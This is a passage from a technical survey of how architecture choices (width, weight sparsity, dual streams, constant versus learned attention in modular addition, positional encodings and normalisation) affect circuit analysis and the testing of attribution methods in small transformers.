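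Adhikari takes the two-layer result as a hint that training produces a circuit based on composition more easily than one that needs two separate subspaces of the residual stream. But the two-layer model differs in more than depth, because it also has twice as many attention weights.

He suggests that circuits in large models may be needlessly complex because one network has to serve many tasks. His experiment can't establish this, because the task became easier as the training became narrower. The names always appear in the same three positions, and he didn't vary the length or structure of the sequences. Each training batch also contained all 60 sequences, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model could handle a sequence it had not seen. The model is still attractive as a test case for an attribution method, because it has only two heads and four or five positions to read, so a researcher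 can work out every contribution by hand.

### Width and superposition

A layer with 128 numbers has room for 128 directions at right angles to each other. A model can store more features than that in superposition, using directions that are not all at right angles. Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, with strength 1, a reading along either of the other two gives −0.5, which a ReLU can set to zero. When the first two are both active with strength 1, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. This works well as long as features are rarely active together.

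Superposition is a problem for any method that looks for a new set of axes, such as principal component analysis or the Local Interaction Basis, because a layer has only as many axes as dimensions. With three features in two dimensions, at least one axis has to mix features, and the edges in the graph mix them too.

The addition model needs little superposition. Its vocabulary is the 113 numbers and "=", fewer than the 128 dimensions of its residual stream, and each of its five frequencies needs only a sine and a cosine. Adhikari's models have less room, because their 8 dimensions are enough for the 8 tokens but must also hold the position embeddings.

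Adding layers puts more demand on the stream's width, because every layer writes to the same stream and an MLP usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers have 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream, and the later layers have just as many. They saw hints that some neurons and heads free up space in the stream by reading what an earlier layer wrote and writing its negative. In an attribution graph, this would appear as two large contributions that cancel out, and we would learn little about the answer from either.

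A wider model has fewer such problems but a larger graph. In the chain form of the addition model, the stream before the MLP has 128 numbers, and the next layer has 640, made up of the 512 neurons and the 128 numbers of the stream that passes alongside them. That allows 81,920 possible edges. Doubling every width would quadruple this to 327,680 for the same task.

To test how well a method handles superposition, a researcher could narrow the addition model's residual stream until it can no longer give each feature its own direction. The researcher might then lose the ground truth, because the narrower model might store its features in overlapping directions, but it might also use fewer frequencies. The researcher would have to find out which before using the model as a test.

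Splitting a fixed width among more heads can make each head easier to describe. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) kept the total width of their language models at 512 and raised the number of heads from 4 to 16. The average difference between the heads' attention patterns rose from 0.42 to 0.85, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, and the loss fell slightly, from 2.86 to 2.80. The difference score compares only where the heads attend on average, and two heads with different patterns can still belong to the same circuit.

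### Training with most weights at zero

A researcher can limit a network's connections during training instead of untangling them afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this with language models trained on Python code, most of them with 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in 1,000.

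The models also have a table that adds a fixed amount to each logit depending on the most recent token. It handles the simple next-token predictions that the direct path makes in an attention-only model, so the few remaining weights don't have to store them.

Weight sparsity is meant to eliminate interference weights, which connect two features only because the features share dimensions. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls this the big advantage of the approach because, if most weights are zero, few neurons can interact and nobody has to guess which interactions are real.

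Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at or below a target after they replaced every other node with its average over the training data. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single entry of the residual stream where a layer reads or writes it. An edge is one nonzero weight.

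At any given loss, the circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. A dense model is an ordinary transformer with nearly all its weights in use. Removing only the nodes in the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

Their clearest example is a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges that closes a string with the matching quotation mark. One neuron in the first MLP is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

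Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for open brackets over all tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. A prediction like this is better evidence for a circuit than a good score in an ablation test, because it concerns inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

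A third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and a head in a later layer uses that copy as a key to find the value. The circuit resembles an induction head, and it also needs two layers because the second head uses the first head's output.

These are best cases. Gao and colleagues chose them because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They think the bracket and variable circuits would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components that Gao and colleagues left out of their description add another 1,217.

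Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little computation. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

When the number of nonzero weights was held constant, a wider model had a lower loss and smaller circuits, because each neuron had fewer connections. A graph of nonzero weights doesn't grow with the number of possible edges, so it avoids the main drawback of width in a dense model.

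It is less certain that the small circuits are faithful to the model. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicated the main results but presents evidence that the extracted circuits don't match what the model computes. Gao and colleagues concede part of this. A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other inputs instead of its average, and in early experiments this test was much harder for their circuits to pass. So a weight-sparse model doesn't come with a known correct circuit, as an InterpBench model does. If an attribution method's results differ from one of these extracted circuits, either could be wrong.

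*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not the case in dense models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) varies sparsity directly, using 8-layer models trained with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of their weights at zero. In the sparsest of these, 10% of the weights are nonzero, about 100 times the share in the sparsest models from Gao and colleagues, so results from the two papers may not apply to the same kind of network.

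### Two streams instead of one

Kerce and Fox restrict where each component can write. Their Dual-Stream Transformer splits the residual stream $x$ into a token stream $x_t$, which starts as the token embeddings, and a context stream $x_e$, which starts at zero. Leaving out normalisation, each layer computes

$$x_t^{(l+1)} = x_t^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}\big(x^{(l)}, x_t^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_e^{(l+1)} = x_e^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}\big(x^{(l)}\big), \qquad x = x_t + x_e$$

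Attention uses the combined stream to compute which positions to attend to, but the content it moves comes only from the token stream. Anything in the context stream must therefore have come from an MLP. As written, the equations also describe a parallel block, since attention and the MLP both take $x^{(l)}$ as input.

In a stricter version, the token stream never changes, and everything the model computes goes into the context stream. Every head then moves only original token embeddings, so no head can pass on another's output, which rules out virtual attention heads. For three attention layers with four heads each and fixed attention weights, 13 of the 125 paths would remain. Heads can still affect where later heads attend. This version had a loss of 2.66, against 2.67 for the version in which both streams change.

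The architecture also limits how the heads' shares of the stream can mix. Independent mixing keeps each share separate, while Kronecker mixing lets a share receive multiples of the others, with one number per pair of heads setting the multiple. For six heads that is 36 numbers, compared with 266,256 in an unrestricted matrix at the width of 516 that Kerce and Fox used. They trained six-layer models on school teaching materials and measured validation loss.

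| Mixing in attention | Mixing in the MLPs | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 2.42 | – |
| Kronecker | Unrestricted | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Unrestricted | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | about 8% |

Kerce and Fox recommend Kronecker mixing, which raises the loss by 2.5%, but that figure understates the total increase because all four models in the comparison already have two streams. In a separate experiment, merging the streams lowered the loss from 2.67 to 2.58, so the split adds about 3%. Their losses also vary a good deal between experiments. Kronecker models with six heads and nearly the same settings have a loss of 2.48 in one table and 2.84 in another, a larger gap than any difference between the mixing schemes.

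The paper gives no circuit sizes and leaves detailed circuit analysis to future work, so nobody can yet compare the design with weight sparsity by circuit size. Its best evidence concerns single heads. On sentences where a word refers back to something mentioned earlier, one head in a model with independent attention attended to the right word 48.3% of the time, compared with 25% to 30% for heads in the unrestricted model. Setting the token stream to zero in a trained model raised the loss by 36%, while setting the context stream to zero raised it by 9.5%. The difference is unsurprising because the token stream holds the input.

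### Whether the circuits match those of dense models

A test model with unusual weights is useful only if methods that work on it might also work on other models. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models do poorly on the same tokens, with about as much overlap as between two dense models trained from different seeds. This shows that the models behave alike, but they could still use different circuits. The failure on long lists is more specific evidence about the circuits. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they too average over brackets, although a different mechanism could cause the same failure.

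In the most direct test so far, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" to an existing dense model. These small translators convert one model's activations into the other's before every attention layer and MLP. They then changed a single channel in the sparse model, the one that distinguishes double from single quotation marks, and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task, predicting whether a line of code should end in a colon. Both tests used four-layer models. The training also pushed the sparse model to imitate the dense one, so the results are not evidence that a sparse model trained on its own would learn the same circuits.

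*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2, a dense model, further so that its attention uses few connections. On indirect object identification and one other standard task, the most important heads before and after this training overlapped only partly, though more than they would by chance. The paper treats this as expected, because the extra training is meant to reorganise the computation. The sparse circuit is therefore at best a partial guide to how the original model works.

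Special training may also be less necessary than it seemed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, and traces circuits using the neurons directly. If this holds widely, dense models are easier to analyze than the argument from superposition suggests.

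An attribution method tested on a model with sparse weights, as on a compiled program, may succeed only because there are so few connections to choose from. It is therefore best to train a sparse and a dense model on the same task and run the method on both. This is easy with the addition model, because the rule Gao and colleagues use takes a few lines of code and the extra computing is negligible for a network of 226,000 weights. But the sparse version may not learn the same algorithm, so the researcher has to check that its logits still depend on a few frequencies before scoring anything against those frequencies.

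## Choosing the form of attention, and how it changes the algorithm learned

In an ordinary transformer, the weight that an attention head gives to each position depends on the tokens. A researcher can instead fix the weights so that every position counts equally. Such a model still learns modular addition perfectly, and its attention layer is just a sum, which is much easier to analyse. But Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that the two kinds of model learn different algorithms, though later work disputes this.

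### Two ways to add on a circle

Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers on a circle. For a modulus $p$ and a whole-number frequency $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/p$. The number $a$ has the coordinates $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$. With $p = 113$ and $k = 1$, neighbouring numbers are about 3.19 degrees apart, so 50 is at 159.3 degrees and 70 is at 223.0 degrees.

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, as one does when counting hours on a clock face. It gets the coordinates of the sum by multiplying the coordinates of the inputs:

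$$\cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb) = \cos(w(a+b))$$

$$\sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb) = \sin(w(a+b))$$

The output layer compares this point with the position of every possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc) = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The result is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. For 50 and 70, the angles add up to 382.3 degrees, which is the same direction as 22.3 degrees, the angle for 7.

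Multiplication is the hard part for a network. Zhong and colleagues attribute it to attention, because a head multiplies its inputs by weights, and with learned attention those weights also depend on the tokens. Constant attention can't multiply this way because its weights are fixed.

The Pizza algorithm needs no multiplication. It averages the two embeddings, which gives the midpoint of the line between them:

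$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The midpoint of 50 and 70 lies at 191.2 degrees, half of 382.3, so the network still has to double the angle. It can do this with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly equal to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. The logits are then

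$$\big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The name comes from the shape of the regions. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc.

The Pizza formula is the Clock formula multiplied by the distance from the circle's centre to the midpoint of the two numbers. This distance is almost zero when the numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle. The table compares 50 + 70 with 10 + 66 at frequency 1.

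| | 50 + 70 | 10 + 66 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 7 | 76 |
| Angle between the two numbers | 64° | 178° |
| Clock score of the correct answer | 1 | 1 |
| Pizza score of the correct answer | 0.85 | 0.014 |
| Clock lead over an answer 20 too high | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Pizza lead over an answer 20 too high | 0.47 | 0.008 |

For 10 + 66, a little noise would be enough to change the Pizza answer. A network can avoid this by using several frequencies at once. At frequency 2, for example, 10 and 66 are only about 3 degrees apart.

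Zhong and colleagues give a minimal recipe that computes each coordinate of the doubled angle from two absolute values. It is too rough to work with only one frequency. For 50 and 70 at frequency 1, it gives an angle of 19.1 degrees, which is closest to 6, while the correct answer is 7. Trained networks use many more neurons. In a simplified network without attention, Zhong and colleagues found 44 neurons used for one circle, and together they doubled the angle almost exactly.

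### How Zhong and colleagues told the two apart

The models were one-layer transformers of the same design as the running example, trained on addition modulo 59. Each model received only the two numbers and gave its answer at the position of the second. Training used 80% of the 3,481 pairs and ran for 20,000 epochs. The paper calls the constant-attention network Model A and the ordinary one Model B. Model A is the Pizza model, although a sentence at the start of the paper's fourth section swaps the labels.

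The first test, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. A sum grows by the same amount whichever term increases by one, but a product such as 3 × 5 grows by 5 when the 3 increases by one and by 3 when the 5 does. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients. It was 99.37% with constant attention and 33.36% with learned attention, which rules out the Clock for the constant-attention model.

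The second test, distance irrelevance, checks whether the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference between $a$ and $b$. It does in the Pizza algorithm and shouldn't in the Clock. The score is the spread of these logits among pairs with the same difference, divided by their spread over all pairs, so a low value means that the difference matters. Constant attention scored 0.17 and learned attention 0.85. Zhong and colleagues put typical Pizza models between 0 and 0.4 and typical Clock models between 0.4 and 1, and they treat this test as decisive for Pizza.

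They also reduced the embeddings of the constant-attention model to one circle at a time and compared all the logits with both formulas. On each of three circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The 75% is weaker evidence for or against the Clock than it may seem, because the formulas differ by only one factor. Even if a network's logits followed the Pizza formula perfectly, the Clock formula would explain about 80% of their variance.

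With a single circle, the constant-attention model got 32.8% of the pairs right, and it failed completely at certain differences between $a$ and $b$, as the Pizza formula predicts. With the first three circles, it got 91.4% right. The learned-attention model needed only three circles to get 100% right.

### Attention rate, width and depth

Constant and learned attention are the two ends of a scale. Zhong and colleagues blended them with a parameter $\alpha$, the attention rate:

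$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha) J$$

Here $M$ is the learned table of attention weights and $J$ is a table of ones. Many one-layer models were trained with random values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At a width of 128, models with a low attention rate were mostly Pizzas and those with a high rate were mostly Clocks, with a sharp change in between. Some models near the boundary may be hybrids, using different algorithms for different circles.

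Zhong and colleagues varied the width of the residual stream from 32 to 512. Wider models needed more attention to learn the Clock rather than Pizza. They suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but does less for attention, whose weights are still single numbers. To check this, they trained models of width 1,024 with ordinary attention, and after several tries they got one that passed both tests for Pizza, with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. Widening the addition model to give its features more room may therefore also change the algorithm it learns.

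These results leave out most of the trained models. Zhong and colleagues kept only the 34% of one-layer transformers whose embeddings formed near-perfect circles. In others the embeddings lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and nobody had worked out how those models add. The threshold was strict, so some of the rejected models may have been nearly circular. With two, three and four layers, the share of circular models fell to about 10%, 12% and 6%. This is a strong reason to use a single layer when a researcher needs a known algorithm to check a method against.

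Small changes to the set-up mattered less. Both algorithms and the boundary between them also appeared with a different activation function (GeLU) and with an equals sign as a third token, as in the running example. Training length did matter in one case, where a model with learned attention showed a Pizza-like pattern early on that faded as training continued.

Constant attention may also shorten training. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) trained models with the dimensions of the running example, but with layer normalisation, on addition modulo 113. With learned attention and a low learning rate, they took 54,160 epochs on average to grok. When he fixed the attention weights at one third per token, all ten seeds reached 100% test accuracy within 20,000 epochs. In the run he plots, training and test accuracy rose together, with no separate phase of memorisation.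 He describes Pizza as partly memorisation. This doesn't fit the results of Zhong and colleagues, whose Pizza models gave correct answers for pairs left out of training.

The drawback of constant attention is that the four heads no longer have separate functions. Each one applies a fixed matrix to the same sum of embeddings, so together they act as one matrix, and the query and key weights have no effect. Such a model can't be used to test whether an attribution method handles a softmax correctly or identifies the right head.

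### How the MLP doubles the angle

Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the MLP doubles the angle mainly by looking at its outputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, explain how it does so. They studied 151 constant-attention models trained on addition modulo 59. (Their summary of the earlier work reverses the attention-rate scale, on which 0 means constant attention.)

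In their main model, nearly every neuron works at one frequency. Its input is a wave in $(a+b)/2$, shifted by some angle $\phi$, and its effect on the logits is a wave in $c$, shifted by almost exactly $2\phi$. The neurons' shifts are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons is close to computing an integral. With $k$ now standing for the frequency in radians, which was $w$ above, and leaving out the factor for the distance of the midpoint, the integral is

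$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\big)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

This works because a ReLU cuts off the negative half of a wave, and the clipped wave contains a component at twice the original frequency. The output weights pick out that component, and the other components cancel when the neurons' outputs are added. The sum approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron acting like one rectangle.

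The sum over real neurons differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. Yip and colleagues also derived upper bounds on the error from the weights alone, without running the model on every input. These bounds, 48% to 70%, are loose, but an explanation with no content would give no bound below 100%. In 100 of the 151 models, every neuron had the same main frequency for its input and output, and in 78 of those 100, the output shift closely matched twice the input shift at every frequency. The account therefore fits about half of the models closely and many of the others in part.

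Yip and colleagues also found a surprise in the logits. In their main model, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the logits and the Pizza formula only 86%, even though constant attention rules out the multiplication that Zhong and colleagues attribute to attention. The explanation is a second, weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. It contributes a term proportional to

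$$-\cos(k(a-b))\,\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

For 10 + 66, the first factor, with its minus sign, is almost 1, so the term strengthens the correct answer where the Pizza formula is weakest. For 50 + 70, the same signed factor is −0.44, so the term slightly weakens an answer that the Pizza formula already strongly favored. Both effects make the logits depend less on the difference between the inputs, and so more like a Clock's logits.

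Zhong and colleagues had seen the same kind of repair, which they call an "accompanying pizza", but removing it from their trained model lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. They suspect that weight decay prunes it during training. That could explain the difference, because they used a weight decay of 2 and Yip and colleagues used 0.01. Either way, an attribution method that assigns some importance to a doubled frequency may well be right, so researchers should check before counting it as an error.

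### Whether there are really two algorithms

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one more general procedure. The paper compares this procedure to the Chinese remainder theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

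A network can do something similar with waves, even when the modulus is prime. For example, the addition model of Nanda and colleagues, which has modulus 113, uses frequency 14. Numbers that are 8 apart are neighbours on this frequency's circle, because 8 × 14 = 112, one short of a full 113. If the correct answer is 7, this frequency gives 15 a score of 0.998, nearly as high as the score of 1 for 7 itself. Another frequency gives high scores to a different set of numbers, and only the correct answer scores high on every frequency. McCracken and colleagues show that the number of frequencies needed to clearly separate the correct answer from the rest grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their account is compatible with that of Zhong and colleagues, because it allows that Clock and Pizza circuits may compute the waves in very different ways.

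Seven months later, many of the same researchers went further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), claiming that constant and learned attention lead to the same algorithm. They looked at the inputs to the MLP neurons, just before the ReLU, where the two algorithms should differ most. The inputs for all pairs should form a circle if attention has already added the angles, and fill a disc if it has only averaged the embeddings.

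They found a disc in both cases. For each frequency they examined, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in these inputs. The disc also appears in two models that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as a Clock and one as a Pizza. In the supposed Clock, the neurons also respond most strongly when $a$ and $b$ are close together on the circle, which was supposed to indicate a Pizza.

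For a larger comparison, they trained 703 models of each of four types: constant attention, learned attention, and two networks without attention, one that adds the embeddings and one that places them side by side. They recorded which pair of inputs activates each neuron most, then measured the distance between the resulting distributions across model types, where 0 means identical. The distance was 0.02 to 0.03 between constant and learned attention, and 0.17 to 0.21 between either of these and the side-by-side network. The neuron inputs in the side-by-side network form a torus, the surface of a ring, because its two embeddings stay separate.

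Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that the Clock's circle can't occur, but the proof assumes that each neuron's input is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. This assumption excludes products, so the argument depends on how well real neurons fit it. Most do, but in models with learned attention, some neurons also receive a wave in $a+b$, which multiplication would produce. They conclude that attention acts in those models as a weak non-linearity, too weak to perform the whole computation.

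Their appendix also weakens the claim that the two kinds of model are nearly the same. The distance between constant and learned attention is 0.775 on gradient symmetricity, which they label a very strong difference, and 0.21 on distance irrelevance. They point out that the scores overlap, so neither test can always identify which kind of attention a model has. That is a fair objection to classifying models with these tests, but the average scores still differ.

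The original claim holds only in a weaker form. The evidence is now against the idea that learned attention gives the MLP a finished sum of angles, at least in the models examined so far. This evidence counts less against the description by Nanda and colleagues than against Zhong and colleagues' version of it, because Nanda and colleagues describe attention and the MLP as combining the rotations together. But the form of attention does change how the output responds to small changes in each input. This matters for circuit analysis because many attribution methods use gradients, and they could give different results on two models that run the same abstract algorithm.

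Newer papers give different accounts. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard model as a Clock, while *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) presents Clock and Pizza as alternatives and mentions the proposed unification. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a model with two attention layers in which attention fetches the values of variables and the MLP adds them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes networks without attention as taking a majority vote over waves, and says each neuron's frequency results from a competition that depends on its random starting weights. This would help explain why the frequencies change with the seed.

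In all these accounts, the network represents numbers as waves at a few frequencies and combines them to score the answers, but the accounts differ on which component does the combining. Checking an attribution method against the frequencies is therefore safer than checking it against a claim that attention, or the MLP, does the multiplication. Before comparing models, a researcher should also compute both of Zhong and colleagues' scores for every seed. They computed gradient symmetricity on 100 random combinations of inputs and output, but a model this small allows an exact calculation over all combinations.

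### How the model learns where a token is

The other choice within attention is how to encode token order. Order doesn't matter for addition. Without position vectors, the running example couldn't distinguish 50 + 70 from 70 + 50, because each head would sum over the tokens with weights that depend only on the tokens themselves. Zhong and colleagues left position vectors out of their attention-free networks, and some of these still learned the Pizza algorithm. They also trained transformers with a separate embedding for each of the two numbers, and the models often aligned the two circles anyway. Removing position vectors from the addition model is therefore a reasonable simplification, and it gives an attribution method one less thing to account for.

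In tasks where order matters, the choice affects which circuits are possible. There are four common designs.

| Design | Where position enters | Effect on a circuit analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | A vector added to each token's embedding | Position is in the residual stream, and any layer can read or copy it |
| Relative bias | A number added to each attention score, depending on distance | Position affects where heads attend but isn't in the stream at the start |
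| Rotary | A rotation of queries and keys, by an angle that depends on position | The effect of distance depends on the tokens being compared |
| None | Nowhere directly | The model may have to work out positions for itself |

The running example uses absolute positions, with learned vectors. If $c_i$ is the content of token $i$ and $p_i$ its position vector, each attention score compares $c_i + p_i$ with $c_j + p_j$. It therefore splits into four parts: content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. A rotary model turns the query and the key by angles that depend on their positions. Only the difference between the two angles affects the score, so turning the key alone by that difference gives the same result. With $q$ for the query at position $i$, $k$ for the key at position $j$ and $R$ for the rotation, the score is

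$$s_{ij} = q \cdot \big(R(j-i)\,k\big)$$

Position enters only through the distance $j - i$, and there is no separate term for it that a researcher could remove.

Induction heads show how this can change a circuit. In the version described earlier, a first head copies information about the previous token to the position of "Lovelace". If the residual stream contains position information, a first head can instead attend from the second "Ada" to the first and copy its position, which a second head then uses to attend to the token after the first "Ada". Elhage and colleagues added position signals only to the queries and keys of their models, so their heads had no position vectors to copy. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a study of how these circuits form in two-layer attention-only models, uses rotary positions, which also stay out of the residual stream.

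A model without position signals can still work out positions if a causal mask lets each token see only itself and earlier tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly then gives the first token a weight of one half at the second position, one third at the third, and so on, and later layers can read the position from that weight. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that a single layer can recover absolute positions in a model with a causal mask and a start marker. Working out positions may add a step to the circuit. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) constructs an induction head without position signals in three layers, the first of which only works out the positions, but it doesn't prove that two layers would be too few.

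The position signal can also change how a circuit is spread over the heads. In *Deconstructing Positional Information*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers with several kinds of position signal to find the distance between two marked words. Rotary models learned fastest and were the most accurate, followed by models with absolute positions. But the rotary model processed position almost entirely through one head in the first layer. Setting that head's output to zero cut accuracy by about 60%, while removing any other head had almost no effect. The model without position signals showed no such concentration, but it had also failed to learn the task, so there was little for a head to specialise in. Gu and colleagues regard the pattern as built into the rotary design. If so, a single important head in a rotary model may reflect the position signal as much as the task.

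On other tasks, rotary positions change the learned circuit very little. *Contextual Counting* (2024) trained one-head models on a counting task. The best models without position signals did considerably better than the best with absolute positions, even though absolute positions allow a model to compute more. The best rotary models had the same circuits as the best models without position signals, and training found these circuits far more reliably with rotary positions. Rotary positions may therefore be a good choice when some seeds fail to learn, as long as the researcher checks that the circuit matches the one in a successful model without position signals.

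Learned position vectors start out random and can stay hard to interpret after training. *Learning interpretable positional encodings in transformers depends on initialization* (2024) compared learned vectors with known true positions in four-layer models with one head per layer. The learned vectors came close to the true positions only when they started small, and the models that learned accurate positions also did better on new data. Starting these vectors near zero takes no extra work and makes any position information in the residual stream easier to recognise.

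## Choosing normalisation and activation functions

The addition model has no layer normalisation, and its MLP uses ReLU. GPT-2 small normalises its residual stream 25 times in each forward pass, before every attention layer, every MLP and the unembedding, and its MLPs use GELU, a smoother function. Either difference can make an attribution method that works on the addition model fail on GPT-2, so a researcher has to decide whether to include layer normalisation, GELU or both in the test model.

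### Why normalisation complicates attribution

Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) works on the stream at one position. It subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned offset $\beta$. With $d$ for the width of the stream and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry,

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta, \qquad \mu=\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2}$$

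Many newer models, including Qwen3 (*Ghost in the Kernel*, 2026), instead use root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm), which divides the entries by their root mean square without subtracting the mean or adding an offset.

In both versions, every entry affects the divisor, which affects every output. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this dependence made their interaction graphs hard to separate into modules. In a stream of 128 numbers, one normalisation step can produce 128 × 128 = 16,384 edges, although it only rescales the numbers.

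A stream with two entries is enough to show the problem. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), the sum of a component (3, 0) written by an attention head and a remainder (0, 4). A readout of (1, 1) adds up the two normalised entries, and the learned scales are 1. The root mean square of 3 and 4 is 3.536, so RMSNorm turns the stream into (0.849, 1.131), and the output is 1.980. (LayerNorm would be a poor example here, because it turns any two unequal numbers into −1 and 1.)

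If we hold the divisor at 3.536, the head contributes 3/3.536 = 0.849. If we remove the head's component instead, the stream becomes (0, 4) and the divisor falls to 2.828. The output then falls by only 0.566, to 1.414, because the smaller divisor increases the contribution of the remaining 4. Multiplying each component by the gradient gives a third value.

| Measure | Head (3, 0) | Remainder (0, 4) | Sum |
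|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the output with the divisor held fixed | 0.849 | 1.131 | 1.980 |
| Drop in the output when the component is removed | 0.566 | 0.566 | 1.131 |
| Component times gradient | 0.136 | −0.136 | 0 |

The shares add up to the output only when the divisor is held fixed. Removal makes the two components look equally important. The gradient method gives a total of zero because doubling the whole stream also doubles the divisor, which leaves the output unchanged. Each number is calculated correctly, but a researcher who compares an attribution from one row with an ablation from another will find a 50% discrepancy.

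### Five treatments

The simplest treatment is to train without normalisation, as with the addition model. This also works for small language models such as Nabeshima's TinyModel, which has 4 layers, 44 million parameters and ReLU activations. PyPI's *TinyModel* page offers it with trained sparse autoencoders and transcoders. For larger models, the post *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* calls training without normalisation very hard or impossible, though it bases this partly on hearsay. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes a compromise in which training starts with ordinary normalisation and gradually replaces it with a fixed rescaling. The main version keeps the last normalisation, which holds the scale of the output steady. A version that removed all normalisation was more fragile.

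In a model that already has LayerNorm, a researcher can fold the fixed parts into neighbouring weights. The next layer multiplies the normalised stream by a matrix $W$, so scaling the columns of $W$ by $\gamma$ and adding $W\beta$ to the layer's bias has the same effect as applying $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Subtracting the mean is also a linear operation, and the layers that write to the stream can do it in advance. For this to be exact, according to *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026), every layer that feeds the normalisation must either be linear or already produce outputs with a mean of zero. Folding does not reduce accuracy, but the model still has to divide the stream by its standard deviation.

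Holding the normalisation divisor at its value for one input, as in direct logit attribution, removes the division from the analysis. This leaves the model's output on that input unchanged, but the analysis can't detect a component that acts by changing the divisor. *RelP* (2025) applies the same rule when it passes attributions backwards through the network, in a modified version of attribution patching.

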